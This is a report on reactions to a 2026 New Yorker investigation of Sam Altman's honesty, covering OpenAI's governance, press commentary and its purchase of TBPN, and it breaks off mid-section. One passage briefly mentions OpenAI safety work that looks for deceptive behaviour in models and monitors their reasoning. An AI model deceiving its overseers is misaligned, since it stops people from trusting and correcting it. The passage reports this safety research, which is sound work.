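# Reactions to The New Yorker's Sam Altman investigation and its consequences for OpenAI

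## What The New Yorker reported about Sam Altman

On 6 April 2026 The New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Farrow and Marantz examined why OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, how he returned within days, and whether his closest colleagues believed what he told them. A large majority of the people they interviewed described his honesty as a concern. Altman disputes some of the episodes in the article, says he does not remember others, and attributes part of the criticism to his dislike of conflict. Over the next two months, Altman, the press and commentators responded to the article. During the same period, a court, members of Congress and state attorneys general dealt with questions about his honesty and investments, some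 of which did not arise from the article.

### A nonprofit with a business inside it

Altman, Elon Musk and a group of AI researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI's *Our structure* still states it in the same terms. AGI means a system that can do any cognitive task a person can.

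OpenAI's nonprofit status helped Altman raise money and recruit staff. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz told David Remnick, the magazine's editor, about a May 2015 email in which Altman proposed to Musk a Manhattan Project for AI. The competitor to beat was Google, and the objection to Google was that it worked for profit. Altman told researchers who feared advanced AI that he was as frightened as they were, and that OpenAI could offer them a good cause in place of Google's salaries. Ilya Sutskever, who became chief scientist, turned down $6 million a year at Google to join.

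*OpenAI #16*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, contains the longest public extracts from the article. According to these extracts, OpenAI's articles of incorporation made benefit to humanity a binding duty, and the founders spoke of preventing an "AGI dictatorship", in which one person would have sole control of the technology. Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, OpenAI's directors had no shareholders to answer to, and they could remove a chief executive whom they did not trust with the mission, even if doing so hurt the business. OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles, also included an unusual promise that people at the company called the merge-and-assist clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

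In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to fund larger-scale research, and Microsoft invested in it. The nonprofit kept control. Investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI then had both investors who expected a return and a board with a duty to put the mission first.

### The 2023 dismissal and the recapitalisation

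In November 2023, four directors, including Sutskever, removed Altman. Their public statement said that he had not been "consistently candid", and they explained almost nothing else. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, called LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but neither could find out what had happened. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that investors looked for the usual reasons for a sudden firing, such as embezzlement. Investors never heard the board's actual argument, which was that many smaller deceptions matter more when the product is as dangerous as AGI might be. Some directors now say they had bad legal advice.

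Altman meanwhile ran what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house in San Francisco. He told the reporters that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. He persuaded investors that the company would collapse without him, and a mass revolt of employees added to the pressure to bring him back. Fortune (2025) described the revolt and Altman's brief stint at Microsoft. Sutskever changed sides. Altman returned within days, most of the directors who had fired him left, and Bret Taylor became chair. Some of the investors who fought for Altman's return told Farrow that they would have worried more if they had known the full complaints.

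The Decoder linked the departures of the following months, including those of Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike, to warnings that OpenAI was putting growth ahead of safety. The company then changed its legal structure. It explained in December 2024 that it had to raise more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at that scale "need conventional equity". When OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a legal duty to also advance a stated mission. The profit caps were removed, and every owner now holds ordinary stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft's 27% was worth about $135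 billion, according to Fortune (2025), and current and former employees and other investors own the remaining 47%.

The nonprofit still controls some of the company's decisions, but not all of them. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that it "remains in control". It does appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, reviewed the terms in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) and judged them much better than OpenAI's first proposal but weaker than the old arrangement. The nonprofit gave up its control of management and its exclusive right to govern AGI. Its mission must come first only in decisions about safety and security. The other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The two boards have the same members,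 with one exception, so the power to hire and fire directors means little if those people put the company first. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to object. One of them preserved the charter, but not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding on the company.

### The article and its two sets of documents

Farrow, who had earlier broken the story about the film producer Harvey Weinstein, and Marantz, a New Yorker staff writer, spent 18 months on the investigation. They interviewed well over 100 people and spoke to Altman more than a dozen times. Counts of the article's length range from 16,000 words (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*) to 18,000 (thezvi). Farrow told The Verge that he left out even true material when Altman persuaded him it was sensational.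 Remnick disclosed on air that the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, has a business agreement with OpenAI.

Two collections of papers support the interviews. Sutskever compiled the first in autumn 2023 to persuade his fellow directors. It contains about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. People in Silicon Valley had long called it "the Ilya Memos". Sutskever was so wary of Altman that he sent the pages as disappearing messages. One memo opens with a list of what Altman shows "a consistent pattern of", and the first entry is "Lying", according to Tech Brew.

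The second collection is larger. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reproduced the thread in which Farrow announced the article and put the collection at more than 200 pages. It centers on the private notes of Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI until he left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and other colleagues to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief rivals. In the notes, Amodei concluded, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

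Sutskever was building a case for Altman's dismissal, so the messages he selected will leave out the days when nothing went wrong. Amodei runs a competitor, but he took his notes while he still worked at OpenAI, so commercial rivalry could more easily have biased his later statements than those notes. Readers cannot check either collection because the public has seen only the passages that Farrow and Marantz quote.

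### The main allegations and Altman's answers

The earliest of the main episodes dates from the summer of 2017, when Altman told US intelligence officials that China was already running an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in federal funding so that OpenAI could keep up. When they asked how he knew, he replied, "I've heard things." He made the claim at several meetings and promised one official evidence, but never provided it. Altman says he does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way, which does not rule out his having said something similar.

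In OpenAI's early years, its leaders also discussed offering the technology to world powers, including China and Russia, and letting them compete for it. Staff came to call this the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then the policy director, told the reporters that co-founder Greg Brockman wanted a prisoner's dilemma in which each government would have to pay because refusing would be dangerous if its rivals paid. Page Hedley, a policy adviser at the time, was aghast at the idea of selling to Vladimir Putin. Executives raised the plan with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about resigning. Hedley believes Altman gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers.

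Brockman says he was not serious. OpenAI calls the plan one of many ideas it considered for a time, and Marantz recalled that one defence was that the discussions were about giving the technology away, not selling it. The discussions themselves are well supported, since Farrow and Marantz had documents from the period and accounts from several participants. It is less clear how close the plan came to being carried out. The approach to a donor suggests that it was more than idle brainstorming, but nobody alleges that OpenAI offered anything to a government.

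As part of a private agreement behind his appointment as chief executive, Altman promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both ever judged it necessary. The promise alarmed directors when they later learned of it, because their chief executive had in effect given himself a second board. All three men confirm that the pact existed but differ over what it meant. Altman disputes that it was a deal for the title and says he took the job only because others asked him to. Brockman calls the promise informal and "purely altruistic", and says he and Sutskever objected to it. The facts are largely agreed, which is unusual for this article. The remaining question is whether a chief executive may make such a promise without telling the directors who hold the real power to dismiss him.

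The allegation most directly related to safety is about the merge-and-assist clause in OpenAI's charter. When Microsoft was negotiating its investment in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, so OpenAI could keep the promise in its charter only with Microsoft's permission. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei told the reporters. He said Altman kept denying that the provision existed until Amodei read the text aloud and made another colleague confirm it. Altman does not remember this. The contract documents can show whether the provision was there, but the evidence for the denial is Amodei's account, which the colleague could confirm or dispute.

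The board had a similar complaint. Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review; thezvi identifies the model as GPT-4. Altman spent many hours briefing the directors and did not mention it. Tasha McCauley, a director, learned of "the breach" only when an employee took her aside after a meeting. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that the matter "was kind of completely ignored". The extract does not include a response from Altman. His omission is harder to judge than a false statement because it may have been careless, and Microsoft had skipped the review. Either way, the board was responsible for overseeing safety and could not do so without knowing about the breach.

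The last main charge is about politics. In 2023 Altman told Congress that AI could "go quite wrong" and asked the government to help prevent that. Biden administration officials told the reporters that he urged the White House to regulate more heavily and complained that its executive order on AI did not go far enough. Meanwhile, OpenAI privately lobbied against bills that resembled his public requests. After Donald Trump took office in 2025, Altman joined the new administration's push to build faster.

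Altman responds that views evolve and that he has had to adapt to changed circumstances, which Farrow said he argues "not totally unfairly". Farrow still thinks it fair to say that Altman has gone from being the safety candidate to opposing regulation, though he concedes that Altman would dispute this. Marantz is more critical and thinks Altman could have argued that new research had made him less alarmed, but did not. Altman used to write that AI might wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal, but he now compares the problem of keeping AI in line with human interests to social media feeds that tempt people to waste time.

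The accounts conflict more sharply on other matters in the article, including Altman's departure from the start-up incubator Y Combinator, the computing power OpenAI promised its superalignment team for work on controlling AI more capable than people, and the review of his conduct that the board commissioned after his return and never published.

### A case that rests on a pattern

Farrow and Marantz write that neither Sutskever's memos nor the other collection "contains a smoking gun". People in Silicon Valley had asked for more than two years what Sutskever saw, assuming that his memos contained one damning fact. The reporters found a long series of incidents, many of them petty. Altman allegedly offered the same job to two people and gave contradictory accounts of who would appear on a live stream. Colleagues remember him claiming to be a ping-pong champion and then proving to be one of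 the worst players in the office. Altman says the claim was probably a joke. Marantz thinks the story took so long to come out because there was no single proof, since something simple would have leaked years earlier.

Dario Amodei's notes describe a meeting at which Altman accused him and his sister, Daniela, of plotting a coup, saying he had this on "good authority" from a senior executive. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied having said anything like that. Someone briefed on the exchange told the reporters that Altman then denied having made the claim, and that Daniela answered, "You just said that." Altman says he accused the two only of "political behavior".

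Each of these stories could have an innocent explanation, such as a bad memory or a misheard remark, but it is less likely that all of them do. This reasoning is sound as long as the witnesses are independent of each other, and to some degree they were. Amodei and Sutskever had never been close friends, left OpenAI years apart, and came to similar conclusions. The argument is weaker to the extent that witnesses already knew of Altman's reputation and interpreted his behaviour in light of it. Farrow says that people in the industry could not stop talking about Altman's honesty, and people who hear such talk can easily take a forgotten promise as another example of dishonesty. Selection also matters, since the 70 pages compiled about Altman collected examples of alleged dishonesty and not the occasions on which he told the truth.

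The standard one applies also affects what the pattern would prove. Sutskever argued that conduct such as offering one job to two people "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI", not that it was a grave wrong. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) noted that some of the directors who read his pages drew the same conclusion, because Altman's role entrusted him with the future of humanity and they could not trust him. Other critics in the article do not care about AGI and object that no large company can run well when its chief executive gives different people incompatible assurances. Microsoft executives made that complaint about a deal with Amazon that OpenAI announced early in 2026, on the same day it reaffirmed Microsoft as exclusive cloud provider for one class of its models. The executives thought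 the deal could conflict with that exclusivity, but OpenAI maintains that it does not breach the Microsoft contract.

Farrow did not come away thinking of Altman as a villain. He believes that Altman often means what he says when he says it, because he senses what the other person wants and then wants it too. Altman's own explanation is similar. He told the reporters that he tends to please people and avoid conflict, that this caused trouble particularly earlier in his career, and that he has at least partly moved past it. If that is right, "lying" may be the wrong word for some of the incidents, because a lie requires an intent to deceive, though this would be little comfort to anyone who had relied on his assurances. A prominent investor who gave Altman the benefit of the doubt in 2023 told Farrow that Altman has not changed enough since. People on a call with the board just after the dismissal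 remember Altman saying, "I can't change my personality." According to thezvi, he neither recalls nor denies saying it.

### What was already public

The outline of this story was known before April 2026. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that after years of such behaviour they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). She also said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. The journalist Karen Hao had reported the doubts of Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and of Sutskever, who said Altman should not have "the finger on the button" for AGI. Hao had also reported complaints by the Amodeis. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal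 reporter Keach Hagey, had traced the conflicts and shifting alliances behind the firing. Mowshowitz, who had covered the dismissal at length, found the new article consistent with his earlier reporting and counted only "a handful of new meaningful details or confirmations". He put the India test among the confirmations.

Farrow credits both Hagey and Hao, but he told The Verge that there had been no definitive account of the evidence behind the allegations and of why it had stayed hidden. The article's main additions are therefore the contents of the memos and notes, which turned a general charge of dishonesty into incidents with dates, witnesses and replies. It also gave the first extensive account of the countries plan and a detailed account of the pact with Brockman and Sutskever. Some of the new material is less well supported. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for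 a Man* (2026) identified as new a warning from the programmer Aaron Swartz, who was in the first Y Combinator class with Altman and told friends that Altman "can never be trusted". Swartz died in 2013, before OpenAI existed, and the article relies on his friends' accounts of what he said.

Farrow also noticed that his sources were very reluctant to let him quote them at the start of his reporting, but several spoke openly by the end. One was Sue Yoon, a former board member, who said under her own name that Altman could convince himself of his shifting sales pitches to the point of "fecklessness".

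## How the press and commentators received the article

Most news outlets that covered the article summarised it, while commentators argued with it. Almost all the commentators, including the one who liked the article least, agreed that the charge of dishonesty against Altman was old. They disagreed about whether stronger evidence for an old charge mattered and whether Farrow and Marantz had presented that evidence fairly.

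### What the news reports led with

The article appeared on a Monday, and Semafor sent readers a short brief on it that evening. The brief opened with the private doubts of people close to Altman about whether he should run OpenAI or lead the development of such a powerful technology at all. It also mentioned the policy proposal OpenAI had released that day. It did not include a reply from Altman, which is understandable in so short an item, but someone who read only the brief would not have learned that he disputes several of the episodes in the article.

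Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco outlet, put the article first in its Monday roundup. In *The long Sam Altman profile that people definitely have opinions about*, Eddie Kim reduced it to one thesis, that many people who have worked with Altman do not trust him. He thought this "not exactly a revelation" to Altman's biggest critics but recommended the article for its details. He also mocked Altman for telling the reporters that he has "very little personal ambition". According to thaiscandemo's *The Future of Open AI* (2026), a blog post that collected early reactions, Peter Kafka of Business Insider also considered the accusation familiar but expected stories like this one to make Altman harder to trust. The next day Fortune ran a column in which Jeremy Kahn asked whether so much drama would hurt OpenAI's planned IPO.

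European coverage followed the same pattern. The trade site Techzine took its headline from Amodei's verdict that the problem was Altman himself, then covered Sutskever's memos, the 2023 dismissal and the complaints about safety. It also highlighted that OpenAI was lobbying against European regulation behind the scenes while Altman was asking the US Senate for strict AI laws. Techzine included no response from Altman or OpenAI, and its summary was harsher than the original in at least one place. Farrow and Marantz wrote that Altman purportedly "dissembles about safety requirements", which can mean concealing something or talking around it, while Techzine wrote that he is said to have lied about safety protocols.

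In Britain, IBTimes UK emphasised insiders who called Altman deceptive and manipulative. It drew on both the article and the thread in which Farrow had announced it. Farrow argued in the thread that the subject was larger than one man's character. According to thaiscandemo, he warned that if the AI boom proved to be a bubble and burst, the damage would spread well beyond OpenAI.

Some outlets chose a narrower subject. On 13 April, a week after the article appeared, Tech Newsday's *New report challenges Sam Altman’s technical credibility* (2026) led with engineers who said that Altman has little experience in programming or machine learning and that this shows when he discusses basic concepts. His technical skill is a side issue in an investigation of honesty. Many technology chief executives are not engineers, and a lack of expertise would count against Altman's candour only if he had claimed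 to have it.

Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’* was more cautious than its headline. It said that the investigation reaches no clear verdict, and that for every insider with concerns, another points to results. The first claim is accurate, but Altman's defenders were a minority of the people Farrow and Marantz interviewed.

The passage that outlets and commentators repeated most was an anonymous board member's description of Altman. The board member told Farrow and Marantz that Altman is "unconstrained by truth" and that he combines a strong wish to be liked with "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving people. The Verge and the AI critic Gary Marcus both based their titles on the first phrase, and Kim singled it out as the quotation he preferred. The line is memorable, but it is one person's assessment of Altman's character. Readers who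 learned of the investigation through its coverage therefore saw the part that is hardest to check, while the better-supported material, such as the contract provision that Amodei found in the Microsoft deal, takes longer to explain and does not fit in a headline.

Semafor, Kim and Techzine added no interviews or documents of their own. Their stories, and others based on the same article, show how widely the allegations spread but do not corroborate them, because they all rely on the same interviews and the same two collections of papers.

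### The authors' interviews

Farrow and Marantz spent much of April discussing their work on radio and podcasts, starting with the magazine's own programme, the New Yorker Radio Hour, which WNYC Studios co-produces. Farrow went on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* and spoke to Robin Young for WBUR's *Ronan Farrow on his revelatory Sam Altman article* (2026), a segment that other public radio stations also carried. The New York Times technology podcast *Hard Fork* discussed the article too. According to the podcast summary site StationLM, the same episode covered Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The two stories broke within days of each other, and Zvi Mowshowitz began a long post about the article on his blog, thezvi, by saying that the real news of the day was Anthropic's effort to patch the flaws Mythos had found.

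Kate Klonick, a law professor, recorded the most legally focused of the interviews, which Lawfare released on 14 April. She and her colleagues discussed possible fraud, safety and alignment problems at OpenAI, and national security, including the countries plan and Altman's dealings in the Gulf. They finished by asking whether any of the legal issues could stop or correct the course of a company that expected to be worth about $1 trillion at its IPO, a question few news reports had raised. The article had described a pattern of conduct rather than made a legal case, so a reader could accept every anecdote about Altman's honesty and still not know whether he had broken a law.

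Marantz gave a more political interview to Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for Barack Obama. Crooked Media's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*, an episode of Favreau's podcast *Offline*, likened Altman to his own chatbot on the grounds that both tell people what they want to hear, whether or not it is true. The two men also discussed whether Altman's wish to run OpenAI in "founder mode", with direct personal control over everything, would lead him to follow other technology oligarchs. Farrow made a related point in Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*, suggesting that the real story went beyond a single executive.

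Farrow and Marantz were the guests on these programmes, so listeners heard Altman's side only as the two writers chose to present it. Their account of it was sometimes generous, but writers on a publicity tour do not face the questions that an opposing lawyer would ask.

By mid-April, coverage had shifted to the attack on Altman's home and his reply to the article. AI Directory, for example, presented the investigation and his reply as one story. In May his honesty made headlines again when he testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk had filed long before the article came out. Fortune's *Sam Altman* page lists an Associated Press report of 12 May in which he described himself in court as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson".

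### Whether an old charge needed new evidence

Gary Marcus had been telling readers not to trust Altman for years, including in a 2024 essay for The Guardian, and he took the article as vindication. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he credited Farrow and Marantz with making the case "significantly more strongly" than he had. That is reasonable, since Marcus had argued from outside the company, mostly from public statements, while the article relies on people who worked with Altman and on documents from the time. Those people had their own reasons for distrusting Altman, so their accounts support Marcus's conclusion independently.

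Marcus also thinks someone outside OpenAI should review Altman's decisions. He asked readers whether they would want Altman alone to decide on releasing a future model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack. Altman does not formally make that decision alone, since the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but the overlap between the two boards weakens that check. Marcus suspects that OpenAI put out its policy proposal that day to draw attention away from its finances, after The Information reported that even OpenAI's chief financial officer had concerns. His only evidence about the timing is what he sees as Altman's habit of answering trouble with hype.

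In *Whoops, The Tech Press Mythologized Another Unethical Asshole*, the technology writer Karl Bode focuses less on Altman than on the journalists who had admired him. He argues that the allegations had been available for years and that reporters ignored them because they depend on access to powerful people. He calls the result "CEO said a thing!" journalism, in which a reporter repeats a chief executive's claim without context, correction or expert analysis. The claim makes the executive look like a visionary, and that reputation makes his next claim newsworthy. Bode believes Musk rose the same way. His argument makes the engineers' complaints about Altman's technical knowledge more important, because they undercut the image of a lone genius that the press had helped to create. His main example is the journalist Kara Swisher, who in 2023 dismissed the directors as a "clod of a board" with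 no good reason to question Altman's candour.

Bode has a point about the years after 2023, because admiring profiles kept appearing even after Helen Toner's public accusations in 2024. His account of the dismissal is less accurate. He writes that the board warned in 2023 that Altman was a compulsive liar with extensive undisclosed financial conflicts of interest, but the board's public statement contained no such warning. He also credits the board with Sutskever's remark about keeping Altman's finger off the button. The directors said so little that November that journalists had almost nothing to evaluate. Technology journalists, among them Karen Hao and Keach Hagey, also produced much of the critical reporting that came before the article. Bode allows for "scattered and refreshing" exceptions, but a good part of what he says everyone should have known came from them.

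He also makes hedged statements sound firmer than they were. After the board member's remark about sociopathy, he quotes a Microsoft executive as repeating the sentiment. The executive said there was "a small but real chance" that people would eventually remember Altman as a fraudster on the scale of Bernie Madoff or Sam Bankman-Fried. That is alarming coming from a business partner, but the executive was describing an unlikely outcome rather than diagnosing Altman.

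Like Bode, Manton Reece, a software developer who had published an essay defending Altman the year before, found little new in the article, but unlike Bode he saw this as a reason to discount it. *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* called the article a rehash of the "not consistently candid" argument from 2023. Reece thought that reporters of Farrow's ability should have investigated where AI stands now and what it will do to the economy and society, instead of writing about "personality quirks and office drama". He also complained that they dismissed some of the most interesting news as rumour, such as the possibility that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, might succeed Altman.

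Reece had drafted this criticism the previous week and discarded it, but he published it on 14 April, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and gunfire hit the house days later. He objected that writing about AI had become too extreme, and that posts that assume the worst about people spread misinformation and might even be dangerous. This part of his post mostly criticizes blog posts he had read over the past year, and he does not claim that the article caused the attack.

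Reece's complaint about scope is fair. The article is about one man, and someone who wants to know what AI will do to employment will learn little from it. But "office drama" describes only some of its contents, such as the stories about one job offered to two people and about who would appear on a live stream. The article also covers the release of a model in India without a required safety review and a discussion of offering advanced AI to rival governments, which are not office drama. Reece does not dispute any particular fact. He says he has seen nothing to convince him that his earlier essay was wrong, which reflects how much weight he gives to the evidence.

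Commentators agreed that there was "very little new" in the article, in Reece's words. This was true of the charge against Altman, but much of the evidence was new. More documentation changes little for people who had already made up their minds about him, in either direction. It matters more to those who had suspended judgment because the board never explained itself.

### Whether the article was fair

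The most detailed assessment came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who does not admire Altman but also reads magazines critically. He answered no to the headline's question of whether Altman can be trusted, and added that Altman used to give the same answer. To show how Altman's position had changed, he picked out an exchange about whether running an AI company demands more integrity than running other companies. Altman had long said that it clearly does. This time he told Farrow and Marantz that many businesses can have a huge effect on society, and only later sent a statement that the job does demand "a heightened level of integrity". Mowshowitz called this an easy question that Altman had failed. Altman would presumably stand by the written statement, but his first answer better shows what he now thinks when nobody has prepared him.

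Mowshowitz found the article mostly fair. He thought it kept within the rules of "bounded distrust", the idea that readers can rely on a reputable outlet not to state outright falsehoods but should be wary of how it selects and frames facts. He still placed it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism. He thought Farrow and Marantz could have cut a good number of items, and that some passages were set up to catch Altman out. When an OpenAI representative was asked for an interview with researchers on "existential safety", the representative replied that this was "not, like, a thing". Mowshowitz sympathised somewhat, because the phrase is not a standard term, but said the representative should have known what it meant and should not have given reporters such a quotation.

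One view was that the article's facts could be right even though its tone overstated them. Other readers did not share this reservation. John Gruber of Daring Fireball called the article "meticulously researched and sourced". Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, disputed its account of how Altman left that company.

Mowshowitz also sides with Altman where he thinks the evidence supports him. He thinks Altman's account of his break with Musk is more accurate than Musk's, and that it fits the history in the article. His support carries more weight than a friend's would, because he generally distrusts Altman and has no reason to favour him over Musk. He also suspects that Altman was open about the dangers of AI for longer than was good for business, although he concedes that this candour may also have helped the business, since OpenAI needed employees who believed in its mission.

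Mowshowitz disagreed with the board member's much-quoted remark that two of Altman's traits, a strong desire to please and indifference to the consequences of deceiving, are "almost never seen in the same person". The board member's reasoning seems to be that someone who wants to be liked should dread being caught in a lie, since the people he has deceived will stop liking him. Mowshowitz replied that the two traits often go together, because a person who wants to be liked in each conversation will say whatever makes that conversation go well and think little about what happens when two listeners compare what they were told. He considers a milder form of this a common cultural attitude, especially in California, and Altman an extreme case.

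Mowshowitz's argument is more convincing. The board member described a desire to please people "in any given interaction", and someone with such a short-term desire can also be careless about the future. His account also fits Farrow's interpretation of Altman and Altman's view of himself. If he is right, there is less reason to think Altman is a rare psychological type.

Few commentators defended Altman outright, and those who did tended to defend something other than his honesty. Reece argued that other subjects were important. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" defended the company's safety work. He wrote that its alignment team, to which he belongs, still exists and is one of OpenAI's largest research programmes, with some of the most computing power, and that when a particular team dissolves, the reason usually has more to do with people than with the work. When someone asked whether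 colleagues still worked on existential safety under another name, he answered that they did so no more and no less than the original superalignment team. His colleagues look for deceptive behaviour in models, train models to confess to it, and monitor the reasoning models write before answering.

Roon has first-hand knowledge but also an obvious stake in the matter. Mowshowitz accepted his facts and concluded that most of this safety research is useful for present and near-future systems, but he sees no workable plan at OpenAI for controlling AI much more capable than people. He noted that this criticism is far from saying the company does nothing. Even if roon's defence were entirely correct, it would not answer the main allegation, because a company can do good safety research while its chief executive misleads his board.

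One could defend Altman more strongly by arguing from the same evidence that he attempted something very difficult, under great pressure and in a field that changed every few months, and that he disappointed some colleagues because no one could have kept promises made under such different conditions. This would explain his reversals on regulation and the nonprofit structure fairly well. It does not explain the episodes in which he allegedly denied something that was in writing or that he had just said, since changed circumstances cannot make those denials true.

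### OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

OpenAI bought the talk show TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network) four days before the article appeared, so the purchase was not a response to it, although several commentators discussed the two together. TBPN began in 2024. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, broadcast live about technology and finance for three hours every weekday, in the style of a sports programme. Their guests have included Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella and Altman. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported that Coogan told viewers he had known Altman for about 13 years and that Altman had invested in his first company.

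OpenAI did not disclose what it paid for TBPN. Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that put the price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, and added that some OpenAI employees thought the news was an April Fools' joke. TBPN expected about $5 million in advertising revenue for 2025 and hoped to triple that in 2026. Even $100 million would be 20 times the 2025 figure, and OpenAI planned to wind down the advertising business, so it must have wanted the show for something other than its income.

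In a message to OpenAI's staff, Simo wrote that the usual methods of corporate communication do not suit the company, that it should help create a space for "real, constructive conversation" about AI, and that TBPN had already built one (OpenAI, 2026). She also wanted to use the hosts' talent for marketing outside the show. TBPN would belong to OpenAI's strategy organisation and report to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who runs the company's political work. Simo promised that the hosts would keep their editorial independence. Altman called TBPN his favourite technology show and said he did not expect it to go any easier on OpenAI.

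The contract backs this promise with specific terms. The New York Times reporter Mike Isaac posted them under the name "rat king", and Mowshowitz reproduced them. TBPN keeps full control of its daily programming, editorial decisions, guests and schedule, and decides what its hosts say elsewhere. It agrees to include a broad range of views. OpenAI may not direct the editorial calendar, control planning documents, or influence bookings and topics. It also may not substantially alter, close or rename the show, and it gets no rights to the hosts' likenesses.

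As written, these terms are strong, and they deal with direct interference, such as an executive calling to cancel a guest. The published list does not cover the hosts' pay or future at the company, and it names no outsider who could enforce the other terms. Coogan argued that a live show needs no one's permission, since the hosts can say whatever they want on air. Being live protects them from censorship before a broadcast, but it does less to counter the ordinary reluctance to embarrass an employer.

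Mowshowitz did not believe the promise would hold, even if Altman sincerely wanted it to, because he thought a media company that answers to Lehane "is already dead". The journalist known as Shakeel asked how a show could keep full editorial control while reporting to the company's chief lobbyist. Matthew Yglesias, a political commentator, alluded to OpenAI's record of revising its own structure, asking sarcastically who could be trusted to follow the original terms of an arrangement if not Sam Altman. A contract is harder to abandon than a statement of intent, but the parties can change it by agreement, and both parties to this one now work for OpenAI.

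Hays's own statement also gave sceptics some support, because he spoke of moving "from commentary to real impact" in how people around the world receive and understand AI. Wanting to help a technology succeed will sometimes conflict with the work of commenting on it.

Others thought the critics exaggerated the loss. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, disliked the reporting line but said TBPN had never been particularly critical anyway. PPC Land, a marketing news site, made the same point as an accusation, describing a show built on access and affability, which are useful to a company that needs favourable publicity. If they are right, TBPN was already closer to the kind of journalism Bode complains about than to a watchdog, and the sale formalised a relationship that was already close.

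A commentary for Fortune (2026) on 11 April defended the deal. It accepted that the conflict of interest was a valid concern but rejected the assumption that a technology company must turn a show into marketing and drive away its audience. In its view, the new owner needs a business model that preserves editorial quality, and money to invest in it. OpenAI has the money, having just raised $122 billion, but the business model is weak. Once TBPN stops selling advertisements, it has no income that depends on viewers' trust, and its budget depends entirely on the company it is supposed to cover independently.

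Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubted that buying TBPN made sense even for OpenAI. If an independent outlet already says things a company likes, he argued, buying it can only damage the credibility that made its approval valuable. He thought a similar logic applied to the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic funds. Mowshowitz, who says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic to avoid bias, thought the cases differed because the institute would not exist without Anthropic's money, while TBPN was already on the air and profitable. In his view, the public therefore gains something from the institute in exchange for the conflict of interest.

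Axios raised a more practical problem, which is that executives of rival companies may no longer want to appear on a show that OpenAI owns. The contract cannot prevent this because it binds OpenAI, not the guests. The contract promises only that TBPN will be independent. Alex Bores, a New York politician who has sponsored AI safety legislation, wrote that TBPN could prove its independence from Lehane by inviting him on the show.

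## Which of the article's claims were disputed, and with what evidence

Altman responded to many of the article's claims by saying he did not remember the event. Five other claims drew a competing account, and in most of these cases both accounts can be checked against documents or earlier reporting. The five concern how Altman left Y Combinator, how much computing power OpenAI gave its superalignment team, whether the company still works on existential safety, who heard the results of the review that followed his return, and how one director voted on the capped-profit structure.

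### Altman's departure from Y Combinator

Altman was president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator for several years and also ran OpenAI for part of that time. On Daring Fireball, John Gruber reproduced the article's passage about Altman's departure from Y Combinator. Farrow and Marantz write that by 2018 several partners were so frustrated with Altman that they complained to Paul Graham. Graham and Jessica Livingston, his wife and fellow founder, apparently had a frank conversation with Altman. Graham then told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice.

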